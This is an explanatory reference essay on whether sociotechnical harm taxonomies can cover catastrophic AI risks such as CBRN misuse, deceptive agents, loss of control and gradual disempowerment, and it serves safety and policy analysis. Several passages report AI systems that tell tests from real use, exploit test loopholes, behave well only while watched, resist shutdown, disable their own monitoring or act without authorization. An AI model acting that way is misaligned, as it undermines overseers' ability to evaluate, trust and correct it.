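# Whether sociotechnical harm categories can represent catastrophic and loss-of-control AI risks

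## Harm categories, catastrophic risks and what accommodation would require

A harm taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting the damage that AI systems do to people and societies. Product teams go through it before a launch to see what might go wrong, auditors check existing systems against it, and researchers who record AI incidents use it to group similar cases. Most of these taxonomies grew out of work on discrimination, privacy, online abuse and misinformation, and their categories describe harms that researchers had already written about.

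Many AI safety researchers worry about damage on a much larger scale. For example, a terrorist group might use an AI model to help make a biological weapon, an AI system might deceive its testers, or people might lose the ability to stop a system that is doing damage. Researchers disagree about whether the existing harm categories can cover such cases or whether they need separate ones. The answer affects what companies look for before release and what regulators tell them to report.

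Official publications already treat frontier AI risks and broader social harms separately. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition omits them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, on the grounds that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, deal with the broader social effects. A reader who wants a full account of these harms has to combine publications that use different criteria to classify them.

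### Harm, hazard, event, capability and risk

The basic vocabulary comes from product safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define it in *Safety aspects* (2014), a document for people who write safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous event is one that can cause harm, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

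The sharp blade of a kitchen knife is a hazard even if it never cuts anyone. If a small child can reach the knife drawer, there is a hazardous situation. The child grabbing the blade is the hazardous event, and the cut fingers are the harm. ISO/IEC break the probability of harm down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A parent who locks the drawer therefore lowers the risk without changing the hazard.

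A hazard can also be what makes a thing useful, as the blade is to a knife. The same is true of some AI capabilities. ISO and IEC do not define "capability", but AI researchers use it for something a model is able to do, which may become a hazard depending on who uses it and how. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives an example involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The hazard is a model with CBRN capabilities, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the capability as the hazard because the same knowledge of biology serves both medical research and weapons work. Chin concedes that this choice is partly subjective. Another analyst could start the chain with the attacker, or with the safeguard that the developer left out, and get a different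 list of hazards for the same deaths.

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a general standard for organisations of every kind, defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. Organisations usually express a risk in terms of its sources, the potential events, their consequences and their likelihood. An event is any occurrence or change in a set of circumstances, including something expected that fails to happen. The words harm and hazard do not appear among the definitions.

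Neither standard fits AI perfectly. The objectives in the ISO definition can be anything, but the standard is about risks that organisations face, so it covers damage to outsiders mainly when that damage affects something the organisation wants. The ISO/IEC definition starts from injury but covers only health, property and the environment. It leaves out biased hiring software that turns down a qualified woman, and propaganda that distorts an election. AI researchers therefore use "harm" more widely, for any damage that people, groups, societies or the environment actually suffer. This reference does the same, and keeps the ISO/IEC definition of risk. Under this usage, a danger that has not yet come about is a hazard or a risk, however large, and becomes a harm only when someone suffers from it.

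### The five harm themes

A sociotechnical harm arises from a technical system together with the social conditions in which people use it. *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviews published computing research and sorts such harms into five themes. The table gives one example of each theme from the paper.

| Theme | What it covers | A documented case |
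|---|---|---|
| Representational harms | Systems that reinforce the low standing of a social group | Online advertisements containing the word "arrest" appeared more often in searches for Black-identifying first names than for white-identifying ones |
| Allocative harms | Systems that withhold opportunities, resources or information from marginalised groups | Advertisers targeted housing advertisements by race and ethnicity, which left minority groups with fewer homes to choose from |
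| Quality-of-service harms | Systems that work worse for some groups than for others | Speech recognition had a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal harms | Technology that damages relations between people, or a person's sense of self and agency | After a woman left a controlling partner, her car's air conditioning cut out as she drove, and she learned that a second person was connecting to the car through its app |
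| Social-system harms | Damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Automated accounts spread propaganda and create the illusion that a large public agrees with it |

The last row describes a practice, while the others describe findings or episodes. Harms to social systems often reach people indirectly, and Shelby and colleagues note that these harms need not come from any single incident. The themes also overlap. If a speech recogniser mishears a job applicant in a video interview, she has suffered a quality-of-service harm, and if she is turned down for the job because of it, she has also suffered an allocative harm.

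Each theme covers a number of specific harms, some of them large in scale. The social-system harms include the destabilisation of nations and the systemic failure of financial systems, and the discussion of political harms mentions algorithmic systems as weapons of war. Physical harm appears under the interpersonal theme, as one form of diminished health and well-being. The list's creators compare it to an accordion that users can stretch to fit a particular case, and say it would be a mistake to treat it as final.

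### Mass-casualty misuse, deceptive agents and loss of control

Chin defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Three such risks recur in the debate about harm categories.

Misuse for mass casualties is the deliberate use of an AI system to kill or injure very many people. According to Bengio and colleagues, general-purpose AI systems can provide information about making biological and chemical weapons, including details of pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. It is difficult to assess how far material obstacles still hold attackers back. In such misuse the model does what its user wants, and the intention to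 harm comes entirely from people.

A deceptive agent is an AI system that acts on its own over many steps and misleads its users or testers about what it is doing. The definition is based on behaviour, so a system can meet it whether or not it has anything like an intention. It excludes a chatbot that only gets a fact wrong. So far there is more evidence of the conditions for deception than of completed cases of it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and find loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. A model that behaves well only during testing has not injured anyone at that stage, but in the ISO/IEC vocabulary it is a hazard. It is an awkward one because it also makes the testers' estimates of other hazards unreliable.

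Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues define it as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Definitions vary, and a policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". On the loosest reading, a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails already counts. Older AI safety literature treated a sufficiently capable system as either under human control or not. More recent writers allow for degrees, including a slow erosion of human influence in which no system ever seizes power.

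Part of the trouble is that people describe loss of control without defining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares descriptions that refer to losing human control, losing human oversight, or AI systems undermining control, and finds no definition in any of them. It also argues that humans can lose control without an AI system gaining it, because enough disruption can cause the loss. If that is right, a category defined by what an AI system seizes or intends will miss some cases. So will a category that assumes the system has the wrong goals, since loss of control can happen in other ways.

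The three risks can overlap. An agent that deceives its testers may be a step towards loss of control, and a person may deliberately release an agent from human control. The risks still differ in who intends harm and in what would have to go wrong, so a category that suits one of them may not suit another.

### Reported harms and anticipated ones

The five themes came from harms that researchers had described, and many of the examples quote the people affected. The evidence for catastrophic risks is of a different kind. Bengio and colleagues report robust empirical evidence on harms from AI-generated media, for instance, but say the case for risks that depend on future capabilities rests on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. They judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. They considered evidence published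 before December 2025, so they did not assess the AI agents that acted without authorization on real computer systems in 2026.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the assessment of loss-of-control risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers can make the predictions more concrete by testing for precursors, such as whether a system can copy itself without help or resists shutdown. These tests have given early evidence about component capabilities. They do not show that present systems could cause a full loss of control, so anyone adding the results to a list of harms could enter only a capability.

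Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Adding categories to a taxonomy only after harm is reported resolves this dilemma in favour of waiting, whether or not anyone chose that. Waiting does real but limited harm in the case of speech recognition errors, because developers can measure the disparity and correct it, but the first reported harm from an engineered epidemic would already be catastrophic.

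Shelby and colleagues built the five themes so that practitioners could anticipate harms before launch, and they discuss how hard this is for novel systems that have no users yet. They also warn that, although a list makes analysis more systematic, it can narrow its users' imagination and draw attention away from harms that are not on it. That worry is especially relevant to events that have never happened.

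### Four tests for a scheme

To say that a taxonomy can "accommodate" catastrophic risks is vague, so the rest of this reference uses four tests. They are its own yardstick and come from no standard or published taxonomy. A scheme passes them for a given case under these conditions:

- Place: the scheme has a category in which someone can file the case.
- Distinction: filing the case there separates it from cases that are unlike it.
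- Gravity: the entry includes how grave the harm is or would be.
- Cause: the entry points to a cause that somebody can act on.

Suppose that a small group uses an AI model to help it grow and release a pathogen, and ten thousand people die. Any taxonomy can include this attack by adding a category called "other". That category would fit every other case equally well, so including the attack this way tells us almost nothing about the taxonomy. The same category might also contain a chatbot giving a traveller the wrong train time. A count of entries would not show that one incident killed ten thousand people and the other caused a missed connection. A regulator who saw only "other" could not tell whether to restrict access to the model, require better safeguards from its developer, or tighten the sale of laboratory supplies.

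A properly named category can have the same weakness. The deaths in this example are physical harms, so they have an accurate place in the list that Shelby and colleagues compiled, though few people would need the place test to see that. But the list also includes safety failures such as collisions among the sources of diminished health. A collision caused by faulty software calls for better engineering, whereas fixing faults would not have prevented the attack, because the model worked as its users wished. The shared category hides this difference, on which prevention depends.

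The taxonomy comes with a warning against using it to quantify the overall degree of harm a system can do, and it offers no guidance on evaluating or controlling harms. It was not designed to capture severity or cause, so a low mark on those tests does not show that it was badly made. But a company that relied on the taxonomy alone would have to get the missing information elsewhere.

Finding a place for a risk is sometimes hard as well. If testers catch a deceptive agent before release, nobody has been harmed, so a list that strictly contains harms has no category for what they found. Its makers could add one, but the list would then include hazards and become a different kind of list. Each added field also gives the people who fill in the entries more to judge, often without evidence when the case is anticipated. Shelby and colleagues deliberately kept their main categories few enough for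 a practitioner with little knowledge of harms to manage, and a scheme that passed all four tests would probably have to give up some of that simplicity.

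## How a harm taxonomy is built from published research

The five harm themes summarise what computing researchers had written about harm by 2022. Shelby and colleagues derived them from a scoping review, a type of literature review that maps how a field treats a topic. They describe each step of their method, so readers can see where it would have excluded a catastrophic risk.

The reviewers asked how computing researchers conceptualise harms from algorithmic systems, so their question excluded any danger those researchers had not discussed. They also defined these harms as adverse experiences that people have because of a system's deployment and operation. On a strict reading, this definition leaves out damage that an AI agent does while its developer is still testing it.

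### Finding the papers

Shelby and colleagues began their search in February 2022 in the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, a bibliographic database of computing research. They searched for eight phrases: "algorithmic harm", "sociotechnical harm", "AI harm", "ML harm" (for machine learning), "data harm", "harm taxonomy", "allocative harm" and "representational harm". They found 118 papers, or 85 without duplicates.

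Two of the eight search phrases later became names of themes. The reviewers chose them because they had dominated machine learning research on harm since 2017, and the search had to cover that research. None of the eight phrases similarly targets writing on weapons, deception or control. Someone writing about whether a language model could help a terrorist grow a pathogen might well have called this a risk, a threat or a form of misuse. The search would have found that paper only if the writer also used a phrase such as "AI harm".

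The next step could have made up for this. To find sources that discussed harm in different terms, the reviewers followed the references in the papers they had found and searched the output of organisations they knew, including standards bodies and non-profit research institutes. They added 125 sources, more than the database had supplied. These included much-cited work from sociology and other disciplines. But if researchers who study discrimination seldom cite work on weapons, following their citations will seldom lead to such work.

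The reviewers now had 210 sources and kept 172. Each source had to discuss algorithmic technologies and their harms or adverse impacts, and its full text had to be available. Neither criterion required the harm to have happened, so a paper predicting an AI-assisted biological attack would have met both. The search was much more likely to miss such a paper than the reviewers were to exclude it.

Shelby and colleagues do cite some writing on large-scale dangers. They cite *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and others, as an example of an existing taxonomy, but they do not draw on it when they describe the five themes. They use a 2019 article by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, *Bridging Near- and Long-term Concerns about AI*, to support points about financial harm and technological unemployment. The term "existential harm" also appears in their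 paper, but it refers to systems that portray people in overly reductive terms, whereas AI safety researchers use "existential risk" for threats to the survival of humanity.

### From papers to themes

Two of the reviewers independently read the sources and recorded how each one defined or framed harm. They gave each new kind of harm a code, a short label they could reuse for later examples. They stopped looking for sources when further papers yielded no new themes, which qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation, and finished recording in July 2022.

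Saturation shows only that the sources a search found have become repetitive. A review can reach saturation on the harms of hiring software, search engines and social media without finding anything on weapons, if its search never reached that literature.

The reviewers then merged codes with nearly the same meaning, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury". They merged by kind of harm, so the merged codes don't show how many people suffer or how badly. They grouped the remaining codes by the context in which the harms occurred. If one term in a group was broad enough to cover the others and dominated the literature, they named the category after it. They judged dominance by how often sources cited the term, which favours subjects that many people write about.

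Shelby and colleagues made "alienating social groups" a sub-type of harm even though they found only one work in their corpus that described it. The term refers to an image-tagging system failing to acknowledge that someone's membership of a group matters to what a picture shows. They included it because they had decided to adopt the wording of an existing taxonomy of image tagging by Katzman and colleagues. A category for mass-casualty misuse could also have been included on the basis of a single source, but only if they had adopted a taxonomy that already contained one.

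The numbers of initial codes show where the sorting was coarsest:

| Theme | Initial codes | Sub-types in the final taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Representational harms | 14 | 6 |
| Allocative harms | 11 | 2 |
| Quality-of-service harms | 10 | 3 |
| Interpersonal harms | 66 | 4 |
| Social-system harms | 68 | 5 |

Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms already had established names before the review began. They account for 35 of the 169 codes and 11 of the 20 sub-types, or about three codes per sub-type. The interpersonal and social-system themes were developed during the sorting, and their sub-types average about fifteen codes each. The entries closest to catastrophic harm, physical injury and the destabilisation of governments, fall under these two broad themes, where dissimilar cases are most likely to share a category.

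The names can also mislead. The interpersonal sub-type "loss of agency or control" refers to a person's control over their own life. Its example is a person who was distracted at work after a photo application showed her a picture of her dead mother. Someone could misfile a runaway AI system there because the words match.

The reviewers repeated the clustering three times to make the categories clear to people from different disciplines. However, the five stages of their published method do not include a trial with the practitioners who were meant to use the taxonomy. Such a trial might have exposed missing categories, depending on who took part. A team that tests language models for biological knowledge would probably ask where pathogen risks belong, but a team that builds shopping recommendations is unlikely to.

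### The limits that the reviewers acknowledge

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy does not reflect advocacy by the communities that algorithmic systems affect, because they concentrated on academic outlets. Their sources were mostly in English and mainly expressed Western views. They also note that funding, institutional priorities and conference themes influence what computing researchers study, and that scholars may have missed many harms.

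They recommend that future research prioritize harms as affected communities describe them. This would improve the record of harms people already experience, but it would do less to document dangers that no community has experienced. Survivors of epidemics or chemical attacks could describe the consequences of a mass-casualty attack, but not what an AI system would contribute to one.

A taxonomy makes a company less dependent on whatever occurs to the people who happen to make a decision, but it can also narrow their imagination, because they may stop looking once they reach the end of the list. For new types of system, the reviewers suggest starting from known harms and exploring how one leads to another. For instance, when a speech recogniser fails some speakers, they have to do extra work to correct it, and the time they lose is a further harm. This method can uncover new harms that grow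 out of familiar ones. It helps less when the route to the harm is itself unfamiliar, as with an agent that behaves well only while testers are watching.

### Reusing the themes for disability

Other researchers can use an existing taxonomy to sort new material, and its boundaries then affect their findings too. Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, used the five themes to review research on disabled people. They found 423 publications, most from 2019 to 2023, and kept 76. The largest groups of rejected papers mentioned disability only in passing or did not analyse harms in any depth.

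The remaining papers rarely named a type of harm, so the researchers had to interpret them. They first identified scenarios in which an algorithmic system affected the well-being of disabled people, and tagged each with every category that applied. For example, when a chatbot in one paper reproduced stereotypes about disability and focused on physical disabilities, they tagged the scenario as both "stereotyping" and "erasing" social groups. In a second pass, they either chose one root harm for a scenario or split the scenario into separate instances, ending with 175 instances in 48 patterns.

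They found every sub-category of the original taxonomy except environmental harm. This is good evidence that the themes work for people the original review had not concentrated on, but weaker evidence that the themes are complete. Wang and colleagues reasoned that harm is an inherently sociotechnical concept, so they searched venues on AI ethics, human-computer interaction and accessibility. This suited their question, but these were also the venues where the five themes were most likely to fit. A reviewer who searched them for catastrophic risks could find few and wrongly conclude that the taxonomy had no gap.

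The reuse also shows how much the coding depends on the coder. Both papers quote the same remark by someone frustrated that image-description applications tend to recognise only two genders. Shelby and colleagues use it to illustrate "denying people the opportunity to self-identify", and Wang and colleagues the erasure of social groups. Both readings are sensible, since the sub-types overlap. If careful researchers can place a real statement in different sub-types, they are likely to disagree at least as much about an event that nobody has seen.

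Wang and colleagues report three patterns that they regard as specific to disability, and they placed all three in existing categories. They classified two as quality-of-service harms: organisations rush or force people into using assistive technology, and people with sensory disabilities may be unable to verify what a system tells them. They classified the third, systems that lend authority to a purely medical view of disability, as a cultural harm.

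Of these, the verification problem is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. A blind person who relies on an automatic description of a photograph cannot check it against the photograph. The service is worse for her than for a sighted user, so this is a quality-of-service harm, which is defined as a disparity between groups. Now suppose engineers rely on an AI system to run an electricity grid and none of them can verify its decisions. The problem is similar and the stakes are much higher, but the category does not apply because the system serves no group better than another.

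### Starting from incidents

Researchers can also build a taxonomy from incident reports. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) combined two public databases of AI incidents and filtered them by hand for cases in which generative AI was at fault, which left 499 incidents. It sorted these into 41 harms in 12 categories and, separately, into 14 failure modes in 4 categories.

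The separate list of failures improves on the five themes because it records how a harm came about as well as what kind of harm it was. But the condition that the AI was at fault is hard to apply to misuse. If a model helps a user make a poison, whether it is at fault depends on whether one expects it to refuse. Coders have to settle this before they can decide whether a case of mass-casualty misuse belongs in the data.

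Incident reports can reveal new harms sooner than published papers, since a journalist can report a new kind of fraud within days, long before a scholar publishes on it. But researchers still need categories to start with. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* started with a combined list from earlier harm taxonomies. The incidents led to significant revisions, including a new category for privacy and security, but the contents of that category came from another published taxonomy.

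*Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy of harms from software that generates speech, was also built from incidents. The researchers identified 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023, annotated them with harms from existing taxonomies, then revised the categories and annotated the incidents again over several rounds. This process can correct a category that fits badly, but it cannot supply an incident that has not occurred. A taxonomy of voice-cloning harms built this way will therefore include fraud and impersonation long before it includes, say, a forged military order that starts a war.

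A broader example is *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), which draws on more than 1,500 incidents and issues, other taxonomies, and advice from topic experts. It has nine top-level categories and 69 sub-categories. Experts and members of the public reviewed it, and the researchers tested it several times with a purpose-built annotation tool. The five stages of the scoping review include no such testing. Wider consultation helps make the categories understandable and can reveal harms that specialists overlook. But because the taxonomy covers harms that people have experienced, consulting more people alone does not add catastrophes that have not happened.

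### Starting from foresight

In a foresight exercise, participants start with a system and consider what could happen, whether or not anything like it has happened before. They might take a model that gives expert laboratory instructions, ask who would want to misuse the instructions and what else an attacker would need, and then trace the consequences. They could then group many of these scenarios by cause or outcome into a taxonomy. Chin's chain from hazard to event to consequence is a framework for this kind of work.

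Shelby and colleagues write that to anticipate harms, people need to consider how a technology's features influence its use, and that this works best when they have a specific use in mind. They also recommend considering existing inequalities and including people with different perspectives. Someone could apply this advice to a biological attack by asking, for instance, which cities would receive vaccines last.

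Foresight exercises can identify events that would never appear in a literature review or an incident database in time, but they have weaknesses that those methods avoid. Participants can always invent another scenario, whereas reviewers can stop when new papers repeat the old ones. Participants also can't easily check whether a scenario is realistic. The resulting categories can reflect the participants' expertise as much as the dangers, since a group of biologists may produce detailed scenarios about pathogens and hardly any about elections. People may also pay more attention to a vivid story about a machine that deceives its makers than to a dull but frequent fault in software that assesses benefit claims.

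### Documented harm and anticipated harm

There are good reasons to prefer documented harms. Others can examine the evidence, dispute it and measure whether a remedy has worked. Documentation also gives people who have already suffered a basis for demanding attention. If a company has one week for a pre-launch review and spends it on hypothetical disasters, a disabled user whose benefits a faulty system has stopped will have to wait, even though her loss is certain and the disasters may never happen. People with little influence have the most to lose if anyone can extend the list by imagining something worse.

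The published record is not entirely fair, which weakens this argument. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge limits that make a person's suffering more likely to count if an academic has written about it in English. Anyone who wants to favour people already harmed therefore has to collect better evidence as well as require it.

The reviewers also included harms that had not yet occurred. Their example of economic loss is a passage arguing that language models may produce work that takes advantage of artists' ideas without breaching copyright, and so may make creative work less profitable. This prediction was reasonable to include, and it entered the taxonomy because the reviewers had found a paper on the risks of language models that made it. A rule against speculation therefore cannot explain why the sub-types leave out mass-casualty misuse. The omission has more to do with which publications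 the reviewers read and which subjects those publications treated as harms.

The case for including anticipated harms in a taxonomy rests on events that can happen only once, or that are unacceptable even once. If people permanently lost control of AI systems, nobody could add a category afterwards and use it to prevent the next case. Even for events that could recur, a short record is a poor guide. Suppose that an attack with an engineered pathogen has a one per cent chance of happening in any given year, independently of other years. A ten-year record would then have about a 90 per cent chance (0.99^10) of containing no such attack, even though the danger is real. If the attack would kill a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, and a taxonomy limited to documented harms would leave them out.

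The calculation works only if someone can defend the one per cent figure. With an invented figure, it would justify a category for almost anything, and people who favour categories based on documented harm are right to press this point. But there is some evidence for anticipating catastrophes. Epidemics and chemical attacks are in the historical record, and developers can test what a model knows about pathogens, although the combination has no precedent. There is less evidence for loss-of-control scenarios, because people have never permanently lost control of a technology that could act on its own.

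A taxonomy can include both observed and anticipated risks and label which is which, as Laura Weidinger and others did in their taxonomy of language-model risks. Readers can then see that speech recognition errors have been measured, while the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic rests on an argument supported by tests. Deciding how much attention each deserves also requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. Neither the kind of harm nor the kind of evidence provides that estimate.

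## Gradual loss of control as a harm to social systems

In one version of loss of control, people and institutions gradually hand decisions over to AI systems, usually for sensible reasons, until they can no longer take those decisions back. This process is close to what harm researchers already study, and along the way it can cause damage that existing harm taxonomies describe.

The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report called gradual loss of control "passive". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises the distinction between passive loss, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or strong trust in the systems' judgement, and active loss, in which an AI system circumvents or opposes human oversight. Passive loss could begin with a hospital's doctors no longer questioning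 a diagnostic program, and active loss with a program disabling its own monitoring. The 2026 paper studies only active loss, on the grounds that it is harder to recover from a system that resists correction than from one that merely behaves unpredictably. But recovery can also be hard when no system resists, if people have lost the skill or authority to correct it.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues focus on scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Their definition doesn't specify how quickly control must be lost, so a gradual loss could meet it. According to heise's news article *AI Safety Report 2026*, the edition classes threats to human autonomy and effects on the job market as systemic risks.

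A loss of control can be passive without being slow. For example, a government at war could hand its air defences to an AI system within weeks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists passivity and speed separately.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Existential risk includes both human extinction and an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to these outcomes. In the decisive version, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. In the accumulative version, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

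Kasirzadeh illustrates the second version with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated recordings and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, and criminals have taken over networks of insecure household devices that they can use to attack infrastructure. Surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, governments are too absorbed in their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

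Kasirzadeh builds this catastrophe out of social risks that taxonomies already list, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption. A harm taxonomy could therefore record each risk, but it would be worse at recording how they interact. The blackout does so much damage because people already distrust their governments and markets are already unstable. Separate entries for propaganda, unemployment and power cuts would not show this.

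Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection is a better explanation of why a collapse would spread than of why nobody could recover from it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without a final shock. They argue that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. A government needs productive taxpayers, soldiers who obey orders and officials who apply the law. If AI systems took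 over this work, the government would have less reason to look after its citizens, and citizens would have less power to make it do so.

Part of the evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues say these governments can become more independent of their citizens because they rely less on taxing them. The comparison supports the argument about taxes, but even an oil-rich government needs human police and clerks, so there is no precedent for a state that could do without people altogether.

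The economic argument is similar. Pay for labour has been around 60 per cent of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Workers influence what firms produce by spending what they earn. If AI systems replaced most workers, households would lose much of this influence unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale. Redistribution would also make people dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

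Gradual loss of control can occur without anyone intending it, even if each AI system does what its operator asks. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while losing influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

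*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. AI development relies on power grids, chip factories and functioning markets. If these decayed along with other institutions, development might stall before people had permanently lost their influence. The criticism applies more strongly to Kasirzadeh's scenario than to relative disempowerment, in which the economy thrives.

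### Agentic systems and collective disempowerment

Fairness and accountability researchers have come to similar concerns by studying existing algorithms. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) ask which features of a system make such harms more likely in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. The co-authors include Shalaleh Rismani, who also worked on the five harm themes, and David Krueger, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

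Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it can reach a goal without being told how, affects the world without a human in between, acts as if it were pursuing a measurable objective, and makes decisions that build on one another over a long period. For example, someone who uses a search engine for a literature review still chooses and reads the papers. A more agentic system could produce the review from the topic alone, and the user might never learn which papers it left out. Chan and colleagues stress that the people who build and deploy an agentic system remain responsible for it.

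The harms they anticipate include systemic and delayed ones, which may result from many decisions that each seem unimportant. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States, an effect a tenant would not see from one lease.

Collective disempowerment occurs when communities lose the capacity to decide together how to govern themselves. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that a few companies and models may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. Voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, but they may have no comparable power over an AI model, and may not find out why it acted as it did.

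Collective disempowerment can occur while some humans remain in control. If power passes from millions of people to the managers of three companies, those managers may still be able to switch the AI systems off. Such a transfer would be a grave political harm, but it differs from a situation in which nobody could restore human decision-making.

### A pathway through a benefits agency

This example is invented, although Kulveit and colleagues describe many of the incentives behind it. A national agency employs 5,000 caseworkers to decide benefit claims. To clear a backlog, it buys software that recommends a decision on each claim. The software handles ordinary claims well but often misjudges seasonal workers, whose incomes are irregular, and caseworkers who follow its advice wrongly refuse some of them. Each refusal is an allocative harm. When refusals accumulate in poor farming districts,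 they also deepen inequality, a socioeconomic harm that belongs under the social-system theme.

The caseworkers stop checking the recommendations because most of them are right. The agency then lets the software settle claims on its own and cuts its staff to 500 over ten years. Few people still know how to judge a claim from the documents. The nearest category is information harm, which covers damage to systems of knowledge, although Shelby and colleagues associate it especially with generative models and recommender systems.

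The seasonal workers appeal to a tribunal that has thousands of cases and uses another AI system to summarise them. The judges usually accept the system's conclusions. Meanwhile, the ministry keeps rewriting the rules so that software can apply them more consistently, until claimants and their lawyers can no longer understand them. The right of appeal still exists but protects people much less, which is a political and civic harm.

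Later, a party wins an election after promising fairer benefits. Its ministers ask what a reform would cost, but no official can check the AI systems' estimate. The ministers learn that returning to human decisions would delay payments for years, and they drop the promise. The political and civic harm now reaches everyone who voted for the reform. Younger people, who have never dealt with a caseworker, no longer expect anyone to explain an official decision. This change in expectations could count as a cultural harm.

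By this time the state raises most of its revenue from AI companies and needs few human employees. Claimants cannot pressure it by striking or withholding taxes, so politicians lose little by ignoring them. The loss of paid work, a socioeconomic harm, has made the political harm harder to repair. No one system took over at a single moment. Chin similarly treats gradual loss of control as a risk that arises from many interacting agents and does not follow a straight line from cause to effect.

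### What the categories add and what they miss

The categories help identify who is harmed first and through which institution. Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about humans in general, whereas the example starts with seasonal workers whose claims an agency has refused. These workers complain years before the failed reform, when restoring human review for irregular incomes would still be cheap. The categories also direct attention to countable harms, such as wrongful refusals by district. They suit slow processes too, since Shelby and colleagues include the accumulative effects of algorithmic systems among social-system harms.

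However, the categories do not show how hard it would be to go back. Suppose the agency wants its 5,000 caseworkers again, and each experienced one can train two recruits a year. Starting with 500, it would have 1,500 after one year and 4,500 after two, and would reach its target during the third. Starting with five, it would not get there until the seventh year. With none, it would have to relearn the work from old files or hire people from elsewhere. If the number of wrongful refusals were the same in all three cases, the harm entries would be identical.

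Even an agency without any caseworkers could rebuild if the government wanted it to and could keep paying people in the meantime. Reversal becomes impossible when nobody who wants it has the power to bring it about. No one knows how to locate that point in advance. Kasirzadeh makes critical thresholds central to the accumulative hypothesis but leaves their values for other work. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points as an open research question. They propose measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in legal processes. These could show the direction of change but not how close a society is to the limit.

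Relative disempowerment is also hard to identify as a harm, because people who are growing richer may not report one. Barrett and colleagues note that some writers regard loss of control as a harm in itself, while the more common view is that it creates a hazardous state, which may lead to harm. On the first view, a prosperous society that can no longer govern itself has already suffered a political harm. On the second, there might be no harm to classify under the taxonomy until the loss of control leads to another one.

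### Ordinary automation and loss of control

Critics can object that this usage makes "loss of control" so broad that it could apply to any organization that buys software. Definitions of the term already vary, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found too little support for a common definition even in other safety-critical industries. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) supports the narrow definition used by Bengio and colleagues because catastrophic cases merit different treatment and greater urgency. If regulators received thousands of "loss of control" reports a year, mostly about payroll errors and badly designed forms, they might overlook one that required an emergency response.

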